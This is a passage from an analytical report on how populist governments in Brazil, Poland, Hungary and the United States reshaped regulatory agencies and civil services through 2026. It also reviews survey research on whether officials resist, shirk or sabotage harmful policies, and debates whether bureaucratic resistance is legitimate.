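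Brazil reversed course fastest, because Bolsonaro had mostly used decrees and appointments. On his first day in office, 1 January 2023, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva abolished the conciliation hearings for environmental fines, and IBAMA got a new president soon afterwards. Enforcement increased within the year. Staffing problems took longer to fix. In January 2024 environmental officials stopped most field inspections in a months-long dispute over pay and careers, which shows that changing the leadership had not repaired the older neglect.

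A coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced PiS in Poland in December 2023, but the president, who was close to PiS, could veto its laws. PiS had changed the administration through legislation, so reversing those changes required legislation too. The new government looked for ways around the veto. Within days it took control of public broadcasting by using its rights as the owner of the companies and then putting them into liquidation. Many lawyers criticised this, including some who had opposed PiS. In 2025 voters elected another president whom PiS supported, so the government still faced the threat of a veto.

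Hungary is the most recent case and the hardest to judge. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, after his 16 years in power. Euronews' *Tartósnak épült, hónapok alatt omlott össze* (2026) reports that by August the head of state, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the state media had all gone. In June, parliament took up a plan to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created to investigate foreign influence (Pester Lloyd, *Behördenumbau und Ermittlungen gegen ehemalige Regierungsspitzen*, 2026). Jaraczewski's *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026) calls the removal of President Tamás Sulyok, and of Péter Polt from the Constitutional Court, perilous but necessary.

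The competition authority (GVH) shows why this is dangerous, because the rules that should have protected the agency from Orbán's government later protected the president whom that government had chosen. Magyar Hírlap's *Átalakul a Gazdasági Versenyhivatal irányítása január 1-jével* (2026) reports that its president, Rigó, received a second six-year term in March 2026, a month before the election. In May, Magyar told him and other senior office-holders to resign by the end of the month. Rigó replied that he had kept his oath, obeyed the law and had no reason to leave. The GVH added that the law forbids anyone to give it instructions.

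In September, according to Herczeg, seven members of the Competition Council, which decides the authority's cases, and eleven managers sent the authority's leaders a letter that in effect asked them to resign. One vice-president did. Hajnal and Boda had found almost no such resistance among Hungarian officials under Orbán, so some experts may have been feigning loyalty then, as Morelli and Sasso's model predicts. Some signatories may also have wanted to win favour with the new government, and the letter is consistent with both explanations.

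On 3 December Tisza MPs introduced a bill to end the terms of Rigó and of the Competition Council's head, András Tóth, on 1 January 2027. The bill's stated purpose is to strengthen the authority's independence. Pester Lloyd's *Novelle soll zum 1. Januar 2027 die Spitze der Wettbewerbsbehörde absetzen* (2026) reports that parliament will debate it under an urgent procedure on 7 December. Orbán's majority used a similar method in 2011, when it cut short the data protection commissioner's fixed term through a reorganisation.

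Cseres thinks removing the head of the Competition Council could raise problems under EU law. A 2019 EU directive allows decision-making members of competition authorities to be dismissed only if they commit serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions for holding their posts. The government can reply that this rule assumes the authority was independent to begin with, and that waiting for Rigó's term to end in 2032 would let a defeated government keep control of competition policy for longer than a full parliamentary term. Both points have some force. Bauer and Becker judge a change by whether it tries to prevent the next government from doing the same, and by that standard much depends on who gets the posts and how. Cseres argues that new leaders will not be enough unless the reform also reduces political influence over the authority and makes it more openly accountable to the public.

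## The United States from 2017 to 2026

Donald Trump's two terms as president make a useful comparison because the leader and most of the agencies are the same. In his first term, from 2017 to 2021, Congress and the courts often limited him, and one of his most far-reaching measures came too late to take effect. He began his second term in January 2025, after Joe Biden's four years in office. This time he used many of the same methods earlier in the term and on a much larger scale, and the Supreme Court removed one of the main legal obstacles.

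### Advisory boards, relocations and Schedule F

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with EPA grants from its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that people who took the agency's money could not advise it independently, but his rule still let scientists employed by regulated companies serve. A year later the agency disbanded a panel of fine-particle specialists who would have advised it on the national limits on soot. Federal courts ruled against the grant rule in 2020, and the agency dropped it.

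In March 2021 Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of two of these committees, more than 40 people, and invited them to apply again. Like Pruitt, he said he was protecting independent advice. Populist and non-populist governments both replace advisers, and the reasons they give don't help much in telling them apart.

In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved two agencies from Washington to Kansas City. One was the Economic Research Service, which analyses food and farming, and the other funds agricultural research. The department said the move would cut costs and bring the agencies closer to farmers. Most of the staff left instead of moving, and Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting chief of staff, called this a wonderful way to streamline government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the research service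 then published fewer reports and that the other agency took longer to process grants. By 2021 both had refilled most of their posts, but largely with newcomers. When the Bureau of Land Management moved 328 posts out of Washington, 41 of the people in them moved and the other 287 retired or found other work.

The Agriculture Department began a larger reorganisation of this kind in Trump's second term. The union AFGE (2026), which is suing to stop the reorganisation, says a judge has paused the deadlines for moving and temporarily barred the department from punishing staff who refuse to move.

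On 21 October 2020, two weeks before the election, Trump issued an executive order to remove job protections from career staff who influence policy. Most career employees can lose their jobs only for misconduct or poor performance, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The law excludes "policy-determining" and similar posts from these protections, which earlier administrations had taken to mean political appointees. The order extended this exclusion to career staff through a new category called Schedule F. GAO later found that agencies had not moved anyone into it, although the government's personnel office, OPM, had approved the transfer of 415 employees at the White House budget office. Biden revoked the order on 22 January 2021.

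### The revived job classification

Trump brought the category back on his first day in office in 2025 and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. Biden's administration had tried to prevent this with a 2024 rule that let employees appeal if an agency reclassified them against their will. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* reports that a new OPM rule, which took effect in March 2026, repealed that protection. Replacing a rule requires public consultation, so Biden's rule probably delayed the change by about a year. OPM adopted the plan even though 94 per cent of the more than 40,000 comments opposed it.

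On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 employees into the new category, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had first expected. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) counts more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, almost all of them senior. The order moved 137 positions at the White House budget office, which has 518 employees, but only 81 at the Agriculture Department, which has more than 74,000. The Commerce Department, which contains the American AI testing body, was among the five departments with the most positions moved.

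Bednar found that many of the jobs moved to Schedule Policy/Career involve procurement, personnel or budgets rather than policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also moved some epidemiologists and physicians. Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* reports that the order covers career staff at independent boards and commissions, and lawyers who decide whether an agency's actions are legal. A government that can dismiss an agency's lawyers and budget officers at will has considerable influence over its specialists, even if the specialists keep their own protections.

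Employees in the new category can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. If they report wrongdoing, their own agency will investigate the complaint instead of the separate Office of Special Counsel, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. OPM (2026) maintains that the bans on political discrimination and whistleblower retaliation still apply, and it has given agencies model policies for enforcing them. But an employee who accuses the head of an agency would have to rely on that agency for protection.

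The administration's case rests on democratic control and good management. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter thought they could remove a serious underperformer. This is a real problem, and the order requires agencies to fill the posts it covers on merit. However, there are bad employees at every level, and the order mainly covers senior people, selected because they influence policy. It also sets aside a separate pool of bonuses for them. In Morelli and Sasso's model, officials who are easy to dismiss become more willing to carry out policies they think are wrong as their posts become more valuable.

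Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026) reports that unions and public service groups combined their lawsuits against the OPM rule in March 2026. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the June order, argues that the new category strips career employees of protections that Congress requires. Bednar suspects that the government kept the first list short and senior to win a favourable ruling and will expand it later, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

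The administration has also dismissed career employees without using the new category. It argues that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, overrides civil service law. In October 2026 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, rejected this argument, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). A federal appeals court has also agreed to consider the question with all its judges sitting. If the administration wins, it will have little need for the new category. *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*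 (Candela 2026), written for a group that supports the employees, calls the case perhaps the most important for federal staff since 1883.

### Staff and budget losses

The largest staff losses came long before the reclassification. In February 2025 agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees, who were mostly new to their jobs and had few rights of appeal. In the dismissal letters, agencies cited the employees' performance as the reason. AGU's *Judge rules that probationary federal workers were fired illegally* (2025) mentions dismissals at the National Science Foundation and at NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency. AGU, a society of earth and space scientists, was one of the plaintiffs in the case.

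In September 2025 a judge ruled that OPM had no power to order these dismissals. He made agencies correct the personnel files but did not order them to give anyone their job back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed, and Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that in August 2026 the government told the appeals court the workers were "simply out of luck".

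Many more people left through a resignation offer, which about 150,000 accepted in return for several months' pay. The director of the Office of Personnel Management said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined. The American Institute of Physics cites an estimate that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, while the number of political appointees across the government rose. The estimate covers all employees, so it is a poor guide to how many scientists left.

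The courts limited some of these measures. AFGE reports that agencies never carried out most of the layoffs that a judge paused in May 2025, even though the Supreme Court later lifted the pause. In September 2026 judges ruled against a plan to halve the staff of the federal disaster agency and blocked an essay question that asked job applicants how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders. AFGE has a stake in these cases, but it also reports that courts dismissed its challenges to the resignation offer and to the closure of the foreign aid agency USAID. It has appealed.

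Congress protected agencies' budgets better than their staff, so an agency could lose many of its people while keeping most of its budget. Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by 57 per cent and the EPA's by more than half. Although Republicans controlled both houses, Congress cut them by only about 3 and 4 per cent respectively. It had also refused deep cuts in his first term.

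### The vaccine advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices is a group of outside experts that advises the CDC on which vaccines people should get and when. Insurers must generally cover the vaccines it recommends, and its decisions determine which vaccines a federal programme provides free to about half of American children.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in the committee. He also complained that Biden's administration had appointed every member, so Trump's could not have chosen a majority before 2028. The second complaint is partly fair, but the CDC may reject the committee's advice, so the administration could have changed vaccine policy openly and left the same experts to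 assess the evidence.

Kennedy named eight new members two days later, several of whom had publicly criticised Covid-19 vaccines. Before their first meeting, a review by CDC staff appeared on the agency's website. It found no link between autism and thimerosal, a preservative in a few flu vaccines. The review then disappeared from the site, and the committee voted to stop recommending flu vaccines that contain the preservative. In December 2025 it also voted to end the recommendation that all newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine. Under the new advice, if the mother had tested negative for the virus, parents and doctors would decide whether to vaccinate the baby.

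In August 2025 the administration dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy denied this. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11 without a vote by the committee, whose members the government had already replaced. In March a federal judge suspended most of the new members' appointments and the committee's votes, ruling that Kennedy had probably broken the law on advisory committees.

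The change in official vaccine advice is well documented, and some states and medical societies issued their own recommendations in response. The effect of the change on disease is much less clear. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years, but the largest outbreak began in January, months before Kennedy replaced the committee's members.

### The February 2025 order and Trump v. Slaughter

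Since the 1980s, a White House office has reviewed major regulations before they take effect, but presidents had exempted independent agencies. On 18 February 2025, Trump ended the exemption by executive order. He also told these agencies to consult the White House about their priorities and follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order covered the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy.

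According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump also removed dozens of officials from independent commissions despite laws that allowed dismissal only for a good reason, and members of at least eight agencies sued. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that he fired Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products. He also dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics, whose agency was not an independent commission.

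The decisive case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". His only stated reason was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts because of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on the same commission and law.

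The Supreme Court overruled that precedent, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's text, which gives the executive power to one president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. He needs subordinates to do that, and the majority argues that unless he can dismiss them, he cannot answer for their actions to voters.

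The majority cites as evidence a 1789 debate in the First Congress over who could remove the head of the new foreign affairs department. A draft bill said the president could. The House replaced this with wording that assumed he already had the power, because the draft might suggest that Congress was granting it. The Court had also ruled in 1926 that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster.

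In *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, the Court made an exception for the FTC on the grounds that the commission had no executive power. Roberts calls this view of the agency "almost fictional". The FTC now enforces about 80 laws, makes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies for large sums.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, apart from impeachment, and leaves Congress to create the offices in question. The British Parliament often restricted the king's power to remove officials, so in her view the majority has given the president a power that even the king lacked. She also disagrees with the majority about the 1789 debate, arguing that the House was deciding whether a dismissal needed the Senate's consent and did not vote on whether Congress could limit the reasons for dismissal.

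The dissent seems to have the stronger argument about what the House decided in 1789. It can cite even a scholar who broadly supports the president's removal power. The majority's best answer is that James Madison, who led the winning side, said Congress had no right to reduce the executive power. Sotomayor also relies on long practice. Congress has protected commissioners this way since 1887, in laws signed by presidents of both parties.

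She warns that the ruling also weakens other safeguards. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, but a president can now get around that limit by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. By the time of the ruling, the commission had only two members, both Republicans.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of the dissent's concern. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it believed the president would not control them. The president now controls them and can veto any law that takes those powers back. Gorsuch therefore wants the Court to return lawmaking power to Congress and the power to judge cases to the courts.

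### The Federal Reserve and the protections that remain

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court instead upheld the Federal Reserve governors' legal protection against dismissal because of what it called the bank's distinct historical tradition. Trump had tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case.

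The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy deserves such an exception. In his *Cook* opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy. His warning is close to the commitment argument for independent regulators in general. But the Court's exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history, so it does not help an agency that lacks a similar past.

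Congress can no longer protect the heads of most agencies that enforce the law from being fired by the president, but the Congressional Research Service lists other options. Congress could take back some of an agency's powers or divide them among several agencies, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can also set procedures by law, including how many members must be present and how many must agree before an agency acts.

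Suppose a commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and every decision needs four votes. The president's three members then need the support of at least one opponent. If the president dismisses both opponents, the other three cannot decide anything. This would protect companies from a partisan investigation, but it would also suit a president who wants the agency to do nothing. Trump's dismissal of one member of the National Labor Relations Board, for example, left it with too few to decide cases for most of 2025.

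The majority also left open a possible exception for agencies that help Congress with its own work, and it distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and informing. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the head of a body that only measures and reports. The scope of this exception is unknown because the Court expressly declined to define the limits of executive power.

### Was independence a myth?

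Defenders of Trump's approach argue that these agencies were never very independent. Jamison (2025), in *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, gives examples from Democratic administrations. Barack Obama's White House pressed the communications regulator to adopt its policy on internet providers, and under Biden the FTC closely followed the president's agenda. Jamison argues that the February 2025 order mostly made existing political influence official, and that cost-benefit reviews might improve the agencies' rules.

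Gorsuch makes a similar point about William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case. Humphrey was a Republican politician with ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated, and he seems to have got the job through party loyalty rather than expertise. Smith (2026) argues that the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* simply restores the constitutional rule and gives the same power to every president, including Trump's opponents.

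This criticism is partly right. Even Sotomayor accepts that the FTC's priorities changed with each new president, and Ennser-Jedenastik's European evidence shows that legal protection does not stop governments from appointing allies. But it does help agency heads keep their jobs when the government changes, and American commissioners have now lost that protection. The president could always choose the FTC's chair and fill seats as terms ended, but some commissioners he had not chosen used to stay on, and they could see the evidence in each case and publish a dissent.

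The majority adds that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. It cites an earlier opinion and a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, but no data on how agencies behaved. The dissent also offers little evidence that independent agencies make better decisions. Both sides argued mainly about what the Constitution allows, and the ruling settles that question without showing whether agencies work better with or without protection from the president.

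Jamison later stressed the other side of the argument, warning in AEI's 2026 article on the erosion of independence that companies will invest less if they cannot rely on stable rules. He suggests replacing job protection with clearer laws, more transparency and rules that nobody can change for a fixed period. These measures could reassure investors even if the president controls the regulator. They would do less to preserve expertise, which agencies need to assess new drugs and notice unfamiliar dangers even when the rules are fixed.

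### Effects so far and effects still predicted

Some of the damage to agencies' work is already visible. In spring 2025 the National Weather Service reduced or suspended balloon launches at several sites because it had too few staff, and that summer it got permission to hire about 450 people. A regulator has also applied political pressure. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a late-night comedian's remarks and hinted at action against broadcasters, saying they could "do this the easy way or the hard way". The *Slaughter* ruling came nine months later, so it cannot have caused this pressure.

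Gorsuch fears a worse outcome, in which a president directs several agencies against one company at the same time. One might open an investigation while another bans a practice the company depends on. The ruling makes this easier, but both this outcome and the fall in investment are still predictions. In early December 2026 the ruling was only five months old, and companies plan large projects over years. If investment falls, economists will struggle to separate the effect of weaker regulators from the effects of tariffs, interest rates and the boom in AI spending.

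The effect of the new job category will be even harder to measure. Bednar recommends watching for sudden, unexplained dismissals among the 8,000 employees. These would be a clear warning, but the category could also have an effect without any dismissals, because employees who know they can lose their jobs may stop objecting.

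## Surveys and experiments with officials and interest groups

Personnel records and court files don't show when officials stop objecting to a government's plans. Researchers have therefore asked officials what they would do if a superior told them to carry out a policy they thought harmful. Most of this work comes from Brazil. American surveys provide evidence on how officials' skills change when they think politicians are taking over their agency, and a survey of interest groups shows who gets to meet regulators under populist governments.

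### What Brazilian officials say they would do

For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2021), Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues surveyed Brazilian federal officials between July and September 2017. They invited 26,616 people at 14 ministries and agencies, and 3,999 (15 per cent) replied. Of these, 1,695 answered all the questions about motivation and sabotage.

The survey asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a government policy that the officials were convinced was against the public interest and could cause significant harm. They then rated how often they would react in each of six ways, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always or almost always".

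| Reaction | Would do this at least "often" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media about the harm | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine the policy inside the agency | 24.4% |

Schuster and colleagues count the four private reactions as sabotage. About 12 per cent of officials would use all four at least often, and 7.5 per cent would rarely or never use any of the six reactions. The figures for quitting are hard to interpret because the answers are frequencies, and an official can quit the same job only once.

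Brazil's president at the time, Michel Temer, was not a populist. He had taken over when Congress impeached Dilma Rousseff, and by September 2017 his approval was 3 per cent in some polls. The researchers chose his presidency because many people doubted both his integrity and his right to govern, so officials who resisted him could plausibly say they were protecting the public. But the question did not mention Temer or any real policy, so the answers are about harmful policies in general, and each official decided what counted as harmful.

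The study measured public service motivation with 16 statements, such as a willingness to risk personal loss to help society. Its main finding is that, on the scale from 0 to 4, officials who scored one point higher on motivation also scored 0.7 points higher on speaking up, 0.5 higher on quitting and 0.2 higher on sabotage. Some of this may be because officials who want to look good claim to be both public-spirited and brave.

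Schuster and colleagues conclude that a bad government gradually gets a more compliant bureaucracy, because the officials most willing to object are also the most willing to leave. Among officials who said they would quit "often" or more, 79 per cent said they would also speak up, compared with 56 per cent of the rest. If all the likely quitters left and nobody replaced them, the share of officials who say they would speak up would fall from 64 to 56 per cent, which is a real loss but still a majority.

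Officials who thought they would be easy to dismiss were less willing to sabotage a policy, but no less willing to speak up. This is only weak reassurance about reforms that weaken job protection, such as the new American job category, because Brazilian career officials have strong tenure and few of those surveyed faced a serious risk of dismissal. Managers were less willing than other staff to sabotage a policy and more willing to object or quit.

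### Asking indirectly

Officials may not admit in a survey that they would disobey, especially when a government ministry helped to run it, as one did here. A list experiment makes the admission safer. Researchers show one group a list of four situations and a second group the same list plus a sensitive fifth one. Each person says only how many of the situations would make them react in a certain way, so nobody can tell which ones they meant. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60 per cent of the second group counted the fifth situation. *Survey Experiments in Brazilian Public Administration* recommends the method for sensitive attitudes and behaviour.

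In a chapter of *Democratic backsliding and public administration*, João Victor Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters used this method with 128 municipal officials in two medium-sized Brazilian cities. The cities had emailed the questionnaire to about 5,000 people, so fewer than 3 per cent took part. The four ordinary situations involved working on a project that was like all the others, required new training, favoured only the official's own political group, or helped groups the official opposed. In the fifth, the project restricted citizens' political rights, such as freedom of expression or the press.

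The officials first said how many of these projects would lead an average civil servant to put in less effort ("shirking" in the study), and then how many would lead one to work against the project ("sabotage").

| Reaction | Average with four situations | Average with five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | 1.95 | 2.80 | 0.84 |
| Sabotage | 1.68 | 2.72 | 1.04 |

Guedes-Neto and Peters conclude that 84 per cent of respondents expected an average civil servant to shirk. The sabotage figure, 1.04, cannot be read as a share of respondents because it would mean 104 per cent. In one of the two cities, it was 1.38. The researchers suggest that the item about political rights made people more willing to count the other projects too. If so, the shirking figure may also be too high. Chance could also explain the result, since with so few respondents the true sabotage figure could plausibly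 lie anywhere between about 0.65 and 1.4.

The wording probably also encouraged high answers. Respondents read that sabotage was a common reaction in public departments, and they answered questions about an average civil servant rather than about themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of what officials expect from colleagues than of what they would do themselves.

The same officials also read a short story about Paulo, a civil servant who refuses to work on a project he considers terrible for the country. In one version the project reduces freedom of expression and of the press, and in the other it does not. Officials rated how likely they would be to do the same as Paulo, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.35 when the project reduced these freedoms and 5.24 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages exclude people who misremembered the story,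 including 26 of the 64 who read the version in which the project did not reduce these freedoms.

Guedes-Neto and Peters think people were less candid when the question was about themselves. But the stories differed in only one respect, and both described the project as terrible, so officials may be about as willing to refuse any policy they consider terrible as one that threatens democracy. The sample is too small to settle this, but the question matters for anyone who hopes officials will resist only when democracy is at stake.

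Larger studies have followed. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) ran list experiments with 557 Brazilian federal treasury attorneys under a far-right president, and found that many were willing to shirk and fewer were willing to sabotage. The municipal study found the opposite order, but this result fits the risks better because sabotage is easier to punish than slow work. In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025) surveyed 942 officials in Brazil, Britain and the United States. The Brazilians were the most willing to resist illiberal policies, followed by the British and then the Americans.

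### Politicization and expertise in American agencies

An agency can also lose expertise because its staff stop learning. Specialist knowledge takes years to build, and much of it is of little use in another job. Officials have less reason to acquire it if they expect political appointees to ignore them.

Mark Richardson surveyed American federal executives for a study published in the Journal of Politics. Civil servants whose policy views differed from those of the political appointees were more likely to see their agency as politicized. Those who saw it as politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise. This neglect of expertise could go unnoticed for a long time, because the officials still have the same posts and qualifications.

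Richardson and David Lewis had already sent a large survey of this kind to 14,698 executives (Vanderbilt University, 2015). It received 3,551 responses between August and December 2014, a rate of 24 per cent (Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, *Survey on the Future of Government Service*, 2015). Barack Obama was president at the time, so the tensions it recorded arose under a non-populist government. Limbocker and Richardson (2016) combined a survey of over 3,500 executives with salary records and found that officials who disagreed with political appointees earned less, even after adjusting for merit.

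These studies measure officials' perceptions, which may differ even between two people in the same office. *Personality Traits and Agency Politicization* (2026), based on a 2022 survey of 1,306 federal employees, found that personality, particularly how prone people are to anxiety and other negative emotions, affects how they experience political appointees. An official who is unhappy, or who disagrees with the appointees, might both call the agency politicized and put less effort into the job, even if the appointees never interfered.

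Other research supports parts of Richardson's account. Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, found that executives were more likely to plan to leave when senior staff had little influence over policy. Good job offers elsewhere also made executives more likely to go, unless they had invested heavily in skills specific to their agency. If politicization discourages that investment, it weakens one of the main reasons to stay. Moynihan, in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, adds that politicization makes officials less willing to pass on accurate but unwelcome information.

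### Who gets to meet the regulator

Regulators also get expertise from outside. Hospitals, patients' associations, energy companies and universities can tell them how a rule works in practice, but only if the regulators agree to meet them. In 2019 and 2020, Dobbins and Labanino surveyed more than 400 national interest groups working on energy, health care or higher education in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. The groups reported how often they had met regulatory agencies over 12 months, and how much access they had to governing parties, parliamentary hearings and committees.

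In the three countries with populist governments, groups with good political connections met regulators about once a month, while politically excluded groups had at most about one meeting a year. In Slovenia, groups met regulators about twice a year whether or not they had political connections. These are estimates from a statistical model, in which groups also got more meetings if they supplied expertise and invested in their own staff and organisation.

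Slovenia is the comparison case because it had no populist government when the survey took place and, as a small post-communist member of the EU, it resembles the other countries more than Germany or Sweden would. Janez Janša's populist government took office there in 2020, after the fieldwork. The Loop's *Interest groups in Central and Eastern Europe have become an endangered species* reports that Slovenia's openness to public deliberation then declined too.

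The survey covers each country at only one point in time, so it cannot show that populists caused the difference. Connected groups in Hungary or Poland may have had better access to regulators long before Orbán or Law and Justice came to power. Slovenia may have had its own habits of consultation, and with only one comparison country, the survey cannot separate the effect of its government from its other differences. A second survey in Slovenia under Janša would have been a much better test. If the gap between connected and excluded groups had opened there too, populist rule would be a more convincing explanation.

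Causation could also run the other way, since a group that meets regulators often may learn things that make it useful to a parliamentary committee, and so gain political access. Frequent meetings also do not prove influence, because a regulator may meet a friendly group every month and still reject its proposals.

According to The Loop, Czechia did slightly worse than Poland, although Czech democracy had weakened only marginally under Andrej Babiš's technocratic government. This result is hard to explain by democratic decline alone, so political connections may matter even under populists who leave most democratic institutions intact. They may also have mattered in Czechia before Babiš.

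### Intentions, fear and the people who have left

Officials risk nothing by telling a researcher they would refuse an order, but they may lose their careers if they actually refuse. Brazil's record suggests a large gap between what officials say they would do and what they do. *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance* notes that most experts expected Brazil's strong federal bureaucracy to frustrate Bolsonaro, but his government overcame its resistance in many areas within a few years. Some officials did act, including prosecutors who, according to Guedes-Neto and Peters, signed a petition against Bolsonaro's choice of chief prosecutor in 2019. When the chief prosecutor later sought new recruits for a famous anti-corruption investigation, only twelve career prosecutors applied.

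Fear can also distort answers in the other direction, because experts who feign loyalty at work have good reason to do the same in a questionnaire, and the most frightened may not reply at all. Schuster and colleagues found no sign that people who answered late were less motivated than those who answered early. This is some reassurance about the 15 per cent who replied, but it doesn't show what the other 85 per cent thought.

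Surveys of serving officials miss people who have already left. Suppose an agency has 100 officials, of whom 40 would resist a harmful order, and a new government drives out 30 of those 40. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that only 14 per cent would resist. Officials would seem to have become more obedient, though none had changed their mind. A survey of serving managers in Italian towns, where forced departures rose under populist mayors, would have this problem. The interest-group survey has it too, because groups that had closed down could not answer.

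Researchers can deal with some of these problems by following people over time. Lewis and Limbocker matched American executives' survey answers to personnel records, which show who left and when. Sabotage is harder to check this way, because officials who do it successfully leave no record.

### Whether officials should resist

The usual view in democratic theory is that officials owe loyalty to the elected government, because voters cannot remove an official who blocks a policy they chose. The Ideas Letter points out that Max Weber, who thought democracy needed a professional bureaucracy, also saw a danger in officials who disregard legitimate political decisions.

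In Britain this view is built into the constitution. Yong (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, explains that ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, so the main duty of civil servants is to support the government of the day. That makes it difficult to treat the civil service as a guardian of the constitution. Yong adds that this leaves the civil service vulnerable if a government sets out to weaken democracy.

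Bauer takes the opposing view in his recent work. He argues that the Weberian tradition, in which most officials train, can hardly justify any serious resistance to an elected government. An official who knows only that tradition may therefore help to dismantle the democratic order he has sworn to uphold. Bauer wants officials to see themselves as part of a constitutional system that includes courts, minority rights and a legitimate opposition, as well as elections. He accepts that populism is democratic in the sense that it appeals to a majority. He thinks officials are justified in resisting a government that attacks the courts, minority rights or the opposition, but not one that only changes policy drastically.

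The disagreement is partly about what democracy means. An official who obstructs a populist is undemocratic if democracy means that the majority's choice prevails, but obeying can be undemocratic if it also means that the next election must be fair and the losers must keep their rights. Even someone who accepts Bauer's broader definition can doubt whether officials should apply it. Officials have political views, and Schuster and colleagues concede that an official who thinks he is defending the public interest may be imposing his values on an elected government. The story about Paulo gives this worry some support, because respondents were about as ready to refuse a project that left political freedoms alone as one that did not.

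Venezuela's state oil company is a clear counterexample to the claim by Raadschelders (2025), who defends the guardian role, that bureaucracy is "the only infallible guardrail" against populists, provided that it recruits on merit. The company's engineers and managers were highly professional and largely independent of the government. Many joined the strikes against Hugo Chávez in 2002 and 2003, which showed him whom to remove. Wolfgang Muno and Héctor Briceño report in their chapter of *Democratic backsliding and public administration* that he dismissed about 18,000 employees, including four out of five engineers, and replaced them with supporters.

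Gerry Stoker's chapter in the same book also criticises the profession, arguing that public administration helped create the distrust populists rely on, through performance targets and consultation exercises that made citizens more cynical. On this view, officials who see themselves as defending democracy may overlook their own part in the problem. Stoker wants them to find better ways of working instead of just resisting populists.

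Bauer's practical proposals are less controversial than his theory. They include ethics training, stronger legal safeguards and networks that support officials under pressure. Schoenberger describes an experiment with 2,481 Brazilian officials which suggests that such support matters. Officials were more willing to resist openly when the situation they read about included supportive colleagues, professional associations and credible ways to raise concerns. They were less willing to resist silently when their colleagues disagreed with them.

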